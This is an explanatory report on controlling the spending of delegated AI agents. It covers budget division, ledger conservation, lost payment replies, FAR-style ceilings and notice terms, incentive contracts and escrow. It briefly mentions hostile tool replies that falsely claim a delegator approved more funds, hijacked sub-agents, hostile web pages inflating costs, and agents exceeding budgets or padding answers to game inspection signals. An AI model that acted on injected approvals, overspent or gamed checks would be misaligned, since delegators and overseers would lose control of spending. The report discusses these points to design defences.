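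Ye and Tan suggest reserving 10% to 15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected resource use, and they suggest three ways to divide the rest. The examples below start with 100,000 tokens, set aside 10,000, and divide the remaining 90,000 among three sub-agents.

| Division | Each child's share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | (*B* − reserve)/*n* | 30,000 each |
| Proportional | In proportion to the estimated difficulty of its subtask | 45,000, 30,000 and 15,000 for difficulties of 3, 2 and 1 |
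| Negotiated | What it requests, up to a cap | 40,000, 35,000 and 15,000 if the first asks for 60,000 and the cap is 40,000 |

Equal shares make sense when nobody knows how hard the subtasks are, but an agent with an easy subtask then holds budget that another may need. Proportional shares depend on forecasting how much each subtask will use, which models do poorly. If agents negotiate their shares, they have a reason to request too much, as SelfBudgeter did when it set its own budget, so Ye and Tan cap the requests.

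When a sub-agent finishes, its unused budget joins the reserve in a shared pool. If the first agent in the proportional example uses 25,000 of its 45,000 tokens, the pool grows from 10,000 to 30,000. This helps most when the sub-agents run one after another. If they run in parallel, one may run out before another finishes and returns its unused tokens.

The inequality leaves out the parent's own work. A parent that gives its children all 100,000 tokens and then uses 20,000 to read their reports brings the total to 120,000. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which a parent's own usage plus its children's budgets must fit within the parent's budget. The software checks this before any model call.

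The paper proves that the whole task then stays within the top agent's budget, working up from the bottom of the delegation tree. A branch with only one agent uses only what that agent uses. If every child's branch stays within that child's budget, the parent's own use and that of its children's branches together stay within the parent's budget. The same step applies at each level up to the top. Retries and changes of plan draw on the same budget, so they don't weaken the result. But the proof assumes that each agent keeps to its own budget, and dividing the budget doesn't enforce this.

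### A test on 50 research topics

Ye and Tan tested the conservation rule on a chain of three agents that researched a topic, analysed the findings and wrote a report. The agents had at most 100,000 tokens between them, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The software checked the rule when it handed out the budgets, and no allocation broke it on any of the 50 topics. This shows that the check works, but it is little evidence of how the agents behave, because the software refuses excessive allocations.

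In one of these runs, mentioned earlier, an agent used 56,000 tokens against a limit of 40,000. The allocation was still within the rule, which applies only to the limit and not to actual use. If the other two agents had received the remaining 60,000 tokens and used them all, the run would have consumed 116,000, an excess that even a 15% reserve would not have covered.

The conservation rule therefore limits how much agents are allowed to use, but enforcement determines whether they stay within that limit. Under Ye and Tan's monitor, each agent can exceed its budget by nearly the cost of one call, so with *n* agents and calls that cost up to *m*, total spending can reach almost *B* + *nm*. With 156 agents and calls of up to 20 cents, spending can exceed the cap by about $31. The possible excess grows as a fixed budget is divided among more agents. Reserving the maximum cost before each call,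 as described in the previous section, prevents it.

Ye and Tan also report that quality was more consistent with contracts. Language models graded the reports, and the variance of the grades was about 27 times lower with contracts than without. Most of that difference comes from one failed run without a contract. Excluding that run, the variance was 1.4 times lower with contracts, and the estimated probability that contracts reduced it at all was 88.5%.

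### Budgets that software can copy

Most programs store a budget as an ordinary number, which they can copy without reducing the original. If a program passes a budget of 60 to three sub-agents, each gets its own 60, and together they can use 180. Having them share one number instead can lead to the race condition described earlier.

Khan's remedy uses a feature of the Rust programming language. Each value in Rust has one owner, and when the owner hands the value to another part of the program, the owner loses it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that uses the value again through the old owner. Khan's budget type has no copy operation, and splitting a budget replaces it with two smaller ones that add up to the same total. Khan wrote three versions of the race with this type, and the compiler rejected all of them.

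Khan then ran three sub-agents at the same time, each making one call to a Claude model. The software estimated that each call would cost 31 thousandths of a cent, and each cost 23. Amounts in the table are in the same unit.

| Program | Cap | Sub-agents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared number, no lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared number, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
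| Move-only budget, split three ways | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Move-only budget, split three ways | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

As in Khan's retry test, the 30 runs were nearly identical, so they demonstrate the fault but don't show how often it occurs. The lock, which lets only one sub-agent at a time check and reserve budget, prevented overspending as reliably as the Rust type did. The Rust type has the advantage that the programmer doesn't have to remember the lock. A program that omits the lock can seem to work for a long time, and in this experiment it would have stayed within any cap of 69 or more.

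However, splitting a budget can leave every sub-agent with too little to start. With a cap of 60, each third was 20, less than the estimate of 31, so none of the sub-agents could start. The locked program completed one call from the same budget. If the next sub-agent had waited for that call to settle, 37 would have remained, enough to complete a second call.

A shared pool avoids such unused fragments of budget. In a test with Rig, a Rust framework for agents, Khan gave four sub-agents a common pool of five cents. They spent four cents. The pool served requests in order of arrival, and the sub-agents completed 11, 4, 6 and 2 calls. A shared pool caps total spending but doesn't guarantee any sub-agent enough to finish its part.

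The budget type adds less than 200 nanoseconds per operation. Cautious estimates are a larger burden because they reserve more money than is spent. Khan calculates that a service running 1,000 sessions a day, at an average cost of 50 cents each, would reserve about $3,000 a day to spend $500, which matters if the operator pays in advance. An estimator that adjusts to earlier calls reduced the median reservation only from 2.5 to 2.1 times the actual cost.

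The compiler's protection also works only within a single running program, so it cannot check what happens when one computer sends a budget to another. None of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue uses Rust, and the Python version can detect a budget's second use only while the program is running. Code libraries that bypass Rust's safety checks could forge a budget.

Software that prevents budgets from being copied can still get the arithmetic wrong. *Concordat* (2026) describes software for running agents that subtracts a child's allowance from its parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100,000 tokens could give a child −50,000 and keep 150,000. The two amounts still add up to 100,000, so checking that the total was unchanged would not have caught the fault. The developers fixed it by requiring amounts to be zero or more. A child also can't have an unlimited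 allowance for a resource that is limited for its parent.

Combining budgets can create the same kind of error. Suppose a reviewing agent receives work from two branches, and each reports 40 units left. If both figures refer to the same 40 units, adding them gives the reviewer 80 units when only 40 exist. Zhu and Wang therefore record where every unit of credit came from, and let two budgets merge only if they share no units. A reviewer can read both branches' results without receiving either branch's budget.

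### A payment whose reply is lost

Even a correctly divided budget can fail when it is split across computers. The table shows what happens in Zhu and Wang's example, where workers A and B have one paid call each, under two rules for handling a reply that never arrives. "Free" is the credit that someone can still spend.

| Event | Refund after timeout: free | Payments made | Hold until certain: free | Payments made |
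|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B pays | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A sends a payment request | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No reply arrives and the controller stops waiting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B tries to pay again | 0 | 2 | 0 (refused) | 1 |
| A's original payment goes through | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Under the refund rule, the budgets add up correctly at every step, but the workers still make one payment too many. When the controller stops waiting, it has no way to distinguish a request from A that the payment service never received from one the service will act on later. Waiting longer makes a late payment less likely but doesn't rule it out.

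Before requesting a payment, Zhu and Wang's software moves the credit into an uncertain state and saves a record that identifies the payment. If it crashes after this but before sending the request, the credit is stuck although no payment took place. Sending the request first would be worse, because a crash could then leave a payment with no record.

If no reply arrives, the software queries the gateway about that payment. A signed receipt lets the software charge the actual cost and release the rest of the reservation. If the gateway never accepted the request, the gateway permanently blocks it, because the original message may still be on its way, and then certifies that nothing happened. Without a receipt or a certificate, the credit stays charged. *AID-Guard* (2026), which describes another system for controlling what agents may do, also doesn't treat a missing response as proof that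 nothing happened.

The remedy has to satisfy two conservation conditions. One concerns the ledger:

available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

Credit is in transit while it moves from one agent's ledger to another's. The other condition is that each real payment must match exactly one operation in the ledger, and no operation may cover two payments. Settled charges, plus the most that unresolved requests could still cost, must stay within the budget.

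At the end of the faulty run, the ledger balances, with two units issued and two spent by B. A also made a payment, but the refund cancelled its entry, so an audit of the ledger alone would not reveal that the real payments exceeded the two units issued.

The guarantee that spending stays within the budget depends on the service that receives the payment. If the service answers queries about past requests and can block old ones, the software can resolve most lost replies. If it only issues receipts, a lost receipt may tie up credit permanently. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can still balance, but nobody can conclude that actual spending stayed within the budget. A delegator therefore has good reason to route large payments through services that answer queries about past requests.

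Payment services often let a program attach an identifier to a request so that a retry doesn't cause a second payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that after a timeout, an agent may change the details, split the purchase or use another tool, so the new request no longer carries the old identifier. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) ties each permission to a specific action and to the user's confirmation of it. If an agent asks for the same permission again, even in a different session, it receives the existing record and no new budget.

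Exact repeats of a request are easier to catch than changed ones. Under Zhu and Wang's rule, however, a changed request needs its own credit, because the credit for the original request stays reserved. The delegator might end up with two laptops, but only if the budget could cover both.

### What the tests cover

Zhu and Wang checked their rules by building a small model of the system, with two units of credit and two workers, and having a program explore every state the model could reach. The program found no violation in 16,592 distinct states. When they changed the model to allow refunds after a timeout, the program quickly found a sequence of steps that broke the rules.

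They also built a prototype with separate databases for the worker and the gateway, and ran it through ten sequences of failures, including lost replies, repeated receipts and payments that completed late. They killed a process nine times while it was working. An independent checker found no violation in any of the ten cases, and it detected the fault in a version that refunded after a timeout.

These tests used no language models or real payment services. The prototype didn't move credit between workers' databases or merge budgets, both of which are central to delegation. Zhu and Wang tested splitting and merging only in a separate model with 21 states. Their mathematical proof covers delegation of any size, but it assumes that gateways are honest, records are reliable, maximum charges can be enforced and agents can't pay outside the system. A company that adopted the design would have to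 show that its own software meets these conditions.

### Branches that lose contact

Sub-agents on different computers can lose their connection to each other and keep working. Suppose the connection fails when one unassigned unit of credit remains and two branches both know about it. If each branch spends that unit and records a balance of zero, their records will agree when they reconnect, and the balance will look correct even though they have made two payments.

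Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can avoid this while letting either branch spend the unit without asking. If only one branch receives a request, it must approve it, since it can't know what the other is doing. If both receive one, the situation looks the same to each branch, so both approve and spend the same unit twice. Choosing at random doesn't help, because both branches may still choose to spend.

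A disconnected branch can therefore safely spend only credit already assigned to it alone. If the controller assigned the unit to the left branch before the connection failed, the right branch must refuse its request or wait, even if the left branch never uses the unit.

During an outage, the amount of work that can continue depends on how the controller divided the budget beforehand. Suppose two branches receive $50 each, then one needs $80 during the outage and the other needs $10. They complete at most $60 of work and leave $40 unused, even though their combined need of $90 was within the $100 budget. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing credit according to expected demand, keeping small emergency reserves in several places, and moving credit before a planned disconnection. Better forecasts would reduce the waste, but the spending limit holds even if the forecasts are wrong.

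Separate shares also limit the damage a hijacked sub-agent can do. It can waste its own credit or tie that credit up in requests that never finish, but it can't spend another sub-agent's share. A common pool offers this protection only if each sub-agent also has its own limit.

### Limits in permissions and shared balances

Another way to control sub-agents is to write a spending limit into the permission each one carries. *AIP* (2026), a proposed system for verifying agents' identities, uses a chain of signed permissions. Each time an agent delegates, it adds a link that can narrow what the next agent may do, including how much it may spend. Each link is 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain with five levels of delegation takes less than a millisecond.

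Such a limit caps what one permission allows but doesn't track how much of the budget remains. A parent with a $100 limit could give two sub-agents permissions of $60 each. Both are narrower than the parent's, so both are valid, but together they allow $120. Zhu and Wang note that AIP leaves it to the software that runs the agents to enforce total spending. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives a simpler case, in which an agent meant to make a single purchase delegates to two purchasing agents that each have permission to buy one item, so together they can buy two.

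| | Limit in each permission | Running shared balance |
|---|---|---|
| What the software checks | Whether this permission allows the action | Whether enough of the total remains |
| First request for $60 from a $100 total | Allowed | Allowed, leaving $40 |
| Second request for $60 from another sub-agent | Allowed | Refused |
| If the balance keeper is unreachable | Checks can continue | The agent must wait or use credit assigned to it earlier |

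Agents that spend from a running balance depend on whoever keeps it, whereas an agent can verify a signed permission without contacting the issuer. The parent could limit each permission to $50 so that the stated limits satisfy the conservation rule. But total spending stays within the budget only if something also subtracts each purchase from the permission that allowed it. Otherwise, a sub-agent could make a $50 purchase twice.

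Zhu and Wang propose combining signed permissions with exclusive credit. The permission determines what a sub-agent may buy, from whom and for what purpose, and the credit determines how much it can still spend. A procurement agent with $50 of credit and permission to buy office equipment could complete a $30 order during an outage, but a second $30 order would fail until the controller could transfer more credit.

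## Price terms that decide who bears an overrun

A budget limits how much agents can spend, and the contract's price terms determine who pays. These terms matter most when the delegatee runs the agent on its own account and bills the delegator. The same retry loop could then cost the delegator hundreds of dollars or nothing, depending on the terms.

### One job under four prices

Suppose a job costs $40 with probability 0.9 and $400 with probability 0.1. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a job is easy or hard, and the delegatee finds out only when it has spent $40 without finishing. For simplicity, assume the delegatee charges just enough to cover its costs.

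Under pay-per-use, the delegator pays for whatever the job takes. The average is

0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $400 = $76

and a single job can cost $400. If the parties add a $100 ceiling, the delegatee may stop work once the charges reach it. The average falls to 0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $100 = $46, but one job in ten remains unfinished.

Under a fixed price, the delegatee promises the finished work for a set sum. It must charge at least $76 to break even, since at that price it gains $36 on each easy job and loses $324 on each hard one. Under pay-per-result, the delegator also pays a set sum, but the delegatee doesn't promise to finish and isn't paid if it fails. After spending $40 on a hard job, it would need to spend another $360 to finish, so it stops unless the fee is at least that high. It spends $40 on every job, collects a fee for nine in ten, and breaks even at a fee of $44.44.

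| Price terms | Average payment | Highest payment | Jobs finished | Who pays for a hard job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay-per-use | $76 | $400 | All | Delegator, $400 |
| Pay-per-use with a $100 ceiling | $46 | $100 | 90% | Delegator, $100 for unfinished work |
| Fixed price of $76 | $76 | $76 | All, if the delegatee keeps its promise | Delegatee, $324 above the price |
| $44.44 per result | $40 | $44.44 | 90% | Delegatee, $40 for unfinished work |

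The ceiling saves money only by leaving the hard jobs undone. If a finished job is worth *V* to the delegator, the average gain is *V* − $76 under pay-per-use and 0.9*V* − $46 under the ceiling. The ceiling is better when *V* is below $300. For a more valuable job, the delegator should be ready to raise the ceiling.

A fixed price suits a delegatee with many customers. On 100 independent jobs, it would expect costs of $7,600, with a standard deviation of $1,080, or 14% of the expected cost. On a single job, the standard deviation is $108, which is more than the $76 price. But spreading the risk across jobs fails if one fault makes many of them expensive at once, or if customers know more about their jobs than the delegatee does. If half the customers with easy jobs recognised them and switched to pay-per-use, the average cost of the remaining jobs would rise to about $105, and the delegatee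 would lose money at the fixed price.

### What each price rewards

Pay-per-use pricing rewards extra consumption. Time-and-materials contracts, which pay for hours worked and materials used, have the same problem. The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook for US government purchasing, says they offer "no positive profit incentive to the contractor for cost control or labor efficiency", so the government has to monitor the work.

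A ceiling limits padding without discouraging it. A dishonest delegatee could stretch every easy job from $40 to $100, which would raise the delegator's average payment from $46 to $100.

With a fixed price, the delegatee keeps whatever it saves. It has good reason to limit retries and avoid tools that return bulky text, because a loop or an outsider's attack uses up its own money. The Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* (2010) explains that a contractor whose costs exceed the price must generally finish at a loss or default. But the delegatee may also save money by doing worse work.

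Pay-per-result encourages a delegatee to pick easy jobs and abandon hard ones. This may be acceptable if the delegator can pass the hard ones to someone else. In June 2026 Mint reported that the software company Intercom charges customers only for the queries that its support agent resolves. Support queries suit this arrangement because there are many of them and a human can take over those the agent fails to resolve. The parties still have to define "resolved" so that the vendor isn't paid when a customer gives up and leaves the chat.

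Vendors that charge by results also take on the risk that model prices will change. Mint says AI developers currently subsidise their services and will eventually have to charge more. A vendor with a fixed fee per result would then earn less per result until it raised the fee, whereas a pay-per-use customer would pay the increase itself.

### Ceilings and notice in federal contracts

US federal contracts offer a tested model for metered work with a ceiling. The standard clause for hourly work is the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Payments under Time-and-Materials and Labor-Hour Contracts* (2021). The contractor promises its best efforts to finish within the ceiling but does not guarantee that it will. If it has reason to believe that the next 30 days' charges will take the total past 85% of the ceiling, it must notify the government's contracting officer and supply a revised estimate with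 reasons. The government owes nothing above the ceiling, and the contractor may stop there unless the officer raises the ceiling in writing. An increase also covers work already done beyond the old ceiling.

The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Limitation of Cost* (1984) applies similar rules to contracts that reimburse the contractor's costs. The contractor must give notice when the next 60 days' costs would take the total past 75% of the estimate, though an agency can choose a period of 30 to 90 days and a threshold of up to 85%. If the work ends without an increase in the estimate, the parties negotiate a fair division of what the contractor has produced or bought, based on each side's share of the costs. Under a related clause, the government releases money in instalments, and the 75% test applies to the amount released so far.

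All this was still the codified text on 13 March 2026, but the government is rewriting the regulation. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 32* told contracting officers to use a rewritten chapter on contract financing from 1 February 2026, so contractors need to check which version their contract contains. *Contractor's Missing Ceiling Price Notification Proves Costly* (fedlift, 2026), an article in a federal contracting newsletter, reports that the rewrite did not change the hourly-work clause.

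The article describes a 2025 ruling that applied that clause strictly. Caduceus Healthcare was working for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) under a ceiling of about $1.43 million. The CDC refused to pay a $146,583 invoice for work in July 2024 because it would have taken the total over the ceiling. Caduceus replied that it had repeatedly raised "budget constraints", including at a meeting that the contracting officer attended. The Civilian Board of Contract Appeals ruled that these remarks did not count as notice. Caduceus had given no revised estimate and had kept working without written authorisation, so it bore the cost.

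The board explained that notice lets the government choose between adding money and stopping the work. That choice is worth more if it comes early. Suppose the hard job in the example would be worth $320 once finished. A delegator who learns that the job is hard after spending $40 should stop and lose the $40, because finishing would cost another $360. If the delegator finds out after spending $85, finishing would cost another $315, which is less than the finished job is worth, so the delegator should continue and lose $80 overall.

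The hourly-work clause also counts "computer usage charges" as materials, on which the government generally pays no profit. If a delegatee passes on its model fees at cost in the same way, it earns nothing from unnecessary tokens. However, the clause lets a contractor charge up to its catalogue or market price for its own commercial products, so a delegatee that used its own model under such a rule could still profit from unnecessary tokens.

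### When a fixed price costs more than it saves

The US government now prefers fixed-price contracts. The White House's *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), an executive order of 30 April, argues that cost-reimbursement contracts give contractors little reason to control costs and often define the required work poorly. It reports that the government committed about $120 billion to such contracts for consulting alone in the 2024 fiscal year. Officials must now justify in writing any contract that is not fixed-price, and the head of the agency must approve those worth $10 million or more at most agencies, or $100 million or more at the defence department. According to *FAR Overhaul Updates for Parts 16 and 52* (2026), the government updated its contracting rules on 1 July to carry out the order.

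Research and development contracts don't need the agency head's approval, although officials must still justify them in writing. The exemption is consistent with the rewritten Federal Acquisition Regulation, under which officials must use a fixed price when the risk is small or predictable and should consider other contract types when they have no reasonable basis for a price. They should not keep using reimbursement once experience allows firmer pricing. A delegator could do the same with agents by paying by usage for the first 50 jobs of a new kind, then using the records to negotiate a fixed price.

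In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, Bajari and Tadelis (2001) explain why a buyer might give up the incentives of a fixed price. In their model, which draws on private construction, a more complete design costs the buyer more before work starts. A fixed price motivates the builder to save money, but anything the design leaves out leads to a costly renegotiation. A cost-plus contract, which reimburses costs and adds a fee, makes the work easier to change. They conclude that cost-plus is better for more complex projects.

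A simplified version of the argument has four quantities. Let *e* be what a fixed price saves through better incentives, *g* the extra cost of writing a full specification, *a* the probability that the job changes anyway, and *r* the cost of renegotiating. The fixed price is cheaper if

*e* > *g* + *ar*

Suppose a fixed price saves $12 per job, but writing the specification costs $2 and renegotiating a job that changes costs $20. If one job in ten changes, these costs average $4 per job, so the fixed price is better. If six in ten change, they average $14, and pay-per-use is better.

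These costs can be large. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* that the costs of adapting highway paving contracts to changes averaged about 10% of the winning bid. Paving is a fairly standard job, while a request such as "improve our website" leaves much more open. But two programs might renegotiate in seconds, which would make *r* smaller and fixed prices practical for more complex work. That advantage disappears if a person has to approve each change.

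Cost-plus contracts are also better suited to urgent work, according to an earlier version of the paper by Bajari and Tadelis (1999). One likely reason is that fixed-price work must wait for a full specification and may stop whenever the parties renegotiate.

### Writing the terms for an AI agent

The federal clauses are written for costs that build up over weeks. An agent spending as fast as the accounting agent in Mandiant's case would spend the last 25% of a $100 ceiling in under two seconds, so its software has to pause the work when it sends the notice. The following terms adapt the clauses to a pay-per-use job with a $100 ceiling. The amounts are examples.

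| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Notice | The delegatee's software pauses the agent at $75, or earlier if it expects the total to exceed $100. It sends the work so far, the amount spent and a revised estimate. |
| Extra funds | Only a signed message from the delegator's named approver raises the ceiling. Without a reply, the agent may use the remaining $25 and then stops. |
| Deadline | The work is due six hours after the start. The clock stops while the delegator considers a request for funds. |
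| Delay damages | The delegatee pays $2 for each hour it is late, up to $20. |
| Cancellation | The delegator may cancel at any time. It pays for usage up to that point and receives the partial work. |

The notice rule uses both measured spending and a forecast because agents predict their own costs badly. A duty that depended only on the agent's belief would give a delegatee a reason not to check. The federal hourly clause has a similar weakness because it refers to what the contractor "has reason to believe".

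The rule on extra funds follows the cost-limitation clause, under which only the contracting officer's written notice can raise the limit. For agents, it also protects against text from outsiders, who might use a tool reply to claim that the delegator has approved another $500. The limit would not change, because the reply lacks the approver's signature. The delegator should also decide whether an increase covers earlier spending above the old limit, as it does in federal contracts. If it does, a delegatee with its own account may keep working past the ceiling in case the delegator later approves an increase.

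Delay damages need a limit, or the delegatee faces the same open-ended loss that the ceiling was meant to spare the delegator. They also need to reflect the delegator's likely loss, because US courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that works as a punishment. Under pay-per-use, a delegatee that is running late might start 50 sub-agents to avoid $10 in delay damages and bill the delegator for all of them. The ceiling limits how much the delegator has to pay in that case.

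A fixed-price contract also needs a term for what happens if the delegatee quits before finishing. Tomašev and colleagues suggest auctioning the job again and charging the defaulting agent the difference in price. Suppose an agent that agreed to $76 has spent $40 when it discovers that the job is hard and will cost $400 in total. If it finishes, it loses $324. If it defaults and the new bidders know the job is hard, they will ask for about $400, and the agent will lose its $40 plus a $324 penalty, so it does better to finish. But if the new bidders don't know, one of them will again bid $76. The first agent then has no difference to pay and loses only $40. The penalty deters default only if the defaulting agent has to reveal what it has learned.

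The same paper proposes that the contract name a backup agent, which takes over automatically if the first agent fails to prove its progress by a deadline. A delegator that needs the work on time might prefer this to an auction. The paper also suggests requiring a waiting period before new bids and charging rising fees for frequent reassignment, so that tasks aren't passed repeatedly between marginal agents.

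### When a fixed fee rewards poor work

Under a fixed or per-result fee, the delegatee gains by doing less. With a $76 fee, replacing a $40 run with a $10 run on a cheaper model raises its profit from $36 to $66. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this form of moral hazard, in which a provider secretly uses a weaker model than the customer expects. It cites earlier research that found such swaps hard to detect from the replies alone.

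One remedy is to pay more for work that passes a check. The required payment depends on how well the check separates good work from bad. Suppose a strong model costs the delegatee $10 more per job than a weak one, and its work passes 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the weak model. If the delegator pays *t* for each pass, the delegatee recovers the extra cost of the strong model when 0.9*t* − 0.6*t* is at least $10, so *t* must be at least about $33. At that minimum, the delegator pays $30 per job on average. If a less reliable check passes the two models' work 80% and 70% of the time, *t* must be at least $100, and the average payment rises to $80. The delegator would therefore gain from paying up to $50 per job for the more reliable check.

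Because good checks are expensive, the paper proposes that the delegator look at a cheap signal first and pay for a closer inspection only if the signal warrants it. *Clause for Concern*, an earlier version of the paper by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, gives the example of generated code. Compiling it is nearly free, while hiring a skilled person to review it costs more but gives better information.

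The delegator sets out the whole scheme before the work begins. The delegatee then chooses a model *i*, which costs it *c*ᵢ, and the delegator observes a signal *k*. If the contract doesn't call for inspection of that signal, the delegator pays *s*ₖ. If it does, the delegator spends *d*ₖ on the inspection, sees a result *j*, and pays *t*ₖⱼ. None of the payments can be negative, so the delegatee never pays a fine. The best contract maximises

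value of the work − payment to the delegatee − cost of inspections

on average, given that the delegatee will choose the model that earns it the most.

Once the list of signals to inspect is fixed, a computer can quickly find this contract's payments by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem. Choosing the list is harder, because 20 possible signals allow more than a million lists. Saig and colleagues prove that the best contract never needs to inspect more signals than a bound set by the number of models. If that bound is three, only 1,351 of the lists need checking.

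They find another shortcut for cases where the inspection is independent of the first signal, as when the delegator runs a fresh set of randomly chosen tests. If more expensive models are also more likely to produce better results, the cheapest way to ensure the most expensive model is used is to pay for at most one signal and one inspection result. Without conditions like these, finding the cheapest payment scheme is NP-hard, and so is getting within any constant factor of it.

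Even the best contract can leave the delegator with nothing. In one of the paper's examples, restated here in dollars, careful work costs the delegatee $1 and is worth $2 to the delegator. The cheap signal is uninformative, and an inspection costs $1. To get careful work, the delegator has to pay $1 for the work and $1 for the inspection, which together equal the work's full value.

### Results on benchmark data

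Saig and colleagues calculated contracts from two sets of benchmark results. The first came from AlpacaEval, which compares models' answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model. The delegatee could choose among OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The cheap signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters, and the inspection was a human comparison with the reference answer. The researchers assumed that an answer better than the reference was worth $2.

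In the best contract, the delegator inspects only short answers and pays 47 cents for those that beat the reference. It pays three cents for a long answer without inspecting it. These terms make GPT-4o the delegatee's most profitable choice and give the delegator an average gain of $1.00 per answer, 14% more than under the best contract that doesn't adapt to the signal.

The second set came from SWE-Bench, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The delegator ran two tests first and could pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for the extra tests if the code had passed both initial ones. When tests cost more, it called for them only if the code had failed both, and at a still higher price it called for none. Adding tests only after two failures probably saves money because a strong model seldom fails both, so the delegator seldom pays for more.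 Of the test counts the researchers tried, three initial tests followed by 17 more gave the cheapest contract.

The researchers calculated how a profit-maximising provider would respond to these contracts, but no provider signed one. The delegator had to know each model's costs and likely results, and the provider could choose only which model to run. A real provider could also alter the signal, for example by padding a weak answer past 250 characters to earn three cents without an inspection. The delegator also needs enough bargaining power to set the terms, which few customers of large AI companies have.

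### Inspecting at random

A delegator can also spend less on inspections by inspecting jobs at random, as *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions* (2024) points out. The paper studies contracts in which the delegator announces a payment and the probability of inspection, and withholds the payment only if it catches the delegatee not doing the agreed work.

Suppose the delegatee saves $20 by skimping but loses its $76 fee if caught, and an inspection always reveals skimping. If the delegator inspects a share *p* of jobs, skimping costs the delegatee $76*p* on average, so *p* must be at least 20/76, or about 26%, to deter it. At $10 per inspection, the delegator spends about $2.63 per job, compared with $10 if it inspected every job. If inspections miss half of the skimping, the delegator has to inspect twice as often.

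*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) considers a delegator with several delegatees and a limited number of inspections to divide among them. In the example above, one inspection per round could cover three delegatees, since their shares total 79%. A fourth would raise the total to 105%, so the delegator would need another inspector or higher fees.

A delegator that rewards good inspection results can inspect less often if it pays more for each one. Suppose it inspects one job in ten and pays $10 for a good result. If it instead inspects one in 20 and pays $20, the delegatee earns the same on average, and the inspection bill halves. Because the delegator can keep cutting the bill this way, in general no best contract exists, as Saig and colleagues prove. The contracts that come close to the lowest possible cost promise enormous payments that almost never fall due, which a real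 delegator couldn't afford and a cautious delegatee wouldn't accept.

A best contract exists again if an inspection can only lower the payment, or if the delegator doesn't commit to an inspection rate in advance. Random inspection then never costs more than checking a fixed list of signals, and in some cases costs less. The first restriction is easier to put in a contract. For example, a delegator might offer $76 for a job and reduce the fee if an inspection finds faults, so the delegatee also knows the most it can earn.

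### Protecting the delegatee

Strict terms can be unfair to the delegatee, the party doing the work. A delegator with a fixed-price contract may add requirements halfway through, cancel after the delegatee has spent its own money, or reject good work to avoid paying. Tomašev and colleagues therefore argue that contracts must protect the delegatee "as rigorously as the delegator". They call for compensation if the delegator cancels a task and a right to renegotiate after unforeseen events. In their framework, the delegatee may be a person or an AI agent.

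Paying the delegatee for work done before a cancellation also benefits the delegator, because a delegatee that expects unpaid work will charge more to cover it. Suppose delegators cancel one job in five after the delegatee has spent $30. If they pay nothing for these jobs, the break-even fixed price rises from $76 to $83.50. If they pay the $30, the price can stay at $76, and the delegators who cancel bear the cost instead of those who don't.

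A right to renegotiate is harder to write. If it covers any job that turns out to be expensive, a delegatee could reopen the contract on every $400 job, and the fixed price would no longer protect the delegator. The parties could limit the right to events outside the delegatee's control, such as an outside service failing or the delegator changing its instructions. They would then have to decide who pays when a hostile web page drives up the cost. The delegatee can screen what its agent reads, which is a reason for the delegatee to bear that risk, unless the delegator told the agent to use that page.

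The right to stop at the ceiling also protects the delegatee. Without it, a ceiling would work like a fixed price, except that the delegatee would receive less for easy jobs. In the example, the delegatee would collect $40 for an easy job and $100 for a hard one that cost it $400, losing an average of $30 per job.

These terms all cost money to negotiate and check. Tomašev and colleagues expect delegators to skip the process for short, low-risk tasks below a certain level of complexity, because it would cost more than the task is worth. On the $40 job, $10 of negotiation would add 25% to the cost. A delegator with many such jobs could agree on standard terms once and reuse them, as federal agencies do with their contract clauses.

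## Escrow, bonds and payment authority with a limit

Price terms determine who owes what, but that party may not pay. A delegatee can disappear after collecting $76 in advance, and a delegator can refuse to pay after receiving the work. A lawsuit over $76 costs more than it recovers, particularly if the other party is an anonymous program. Escrow and bonds avoid this problem by setting money aside before the work starts. For agents that buy things, the payment credential can carry a spending limit that someone other than the agent checks.

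### An escrowed job from deposit to expiry

Tomašev and colleagues put the escrow in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain (a ledger that many computers keep jointly) and pays out money by fixed rules. Suppose the fee is $76 and the delegatee posts a bond of $800. The job then goes through these steps:

1. Deposit. The delegator pays $76 into the escrow program, and the delegatee adds its $800. Neither can withdraw the money alone.
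2. Work. The delegatee does the task and submits the result.
3. Verification. The delegator inspects the result or relies on an outside auditor, a cryptographic proof or a vote among several agents.
4. Release. If the delegator approves the result, or lets an agreed period pass without challenging it, the program pays the fee and returns the bond.
5. Dispute. To challenge the result, the delegator must post a bond that matches the delegatee's, here another $800. If automatic checks can't settle the matter, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it.
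6. Refund. If the panel rules against the delegatee, the program returns the fee to the delegator and takes the delegatee's bond.
7. Expiry. If the delegatee submits nothing by the deadline, the delegator gets the fee back.

The first six steps follow the DeepMind paper, and the expiry rule comes from the on-chain job standard described below. If the delegator discovers an error after the dispute period, the delegatee loses reputation but no money. If A hires B and B hires C, A can claim only against B, so B's bond has to cover C's failures. B then needs a bond from C to recover the loss.

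### Bills that escrow does not cover

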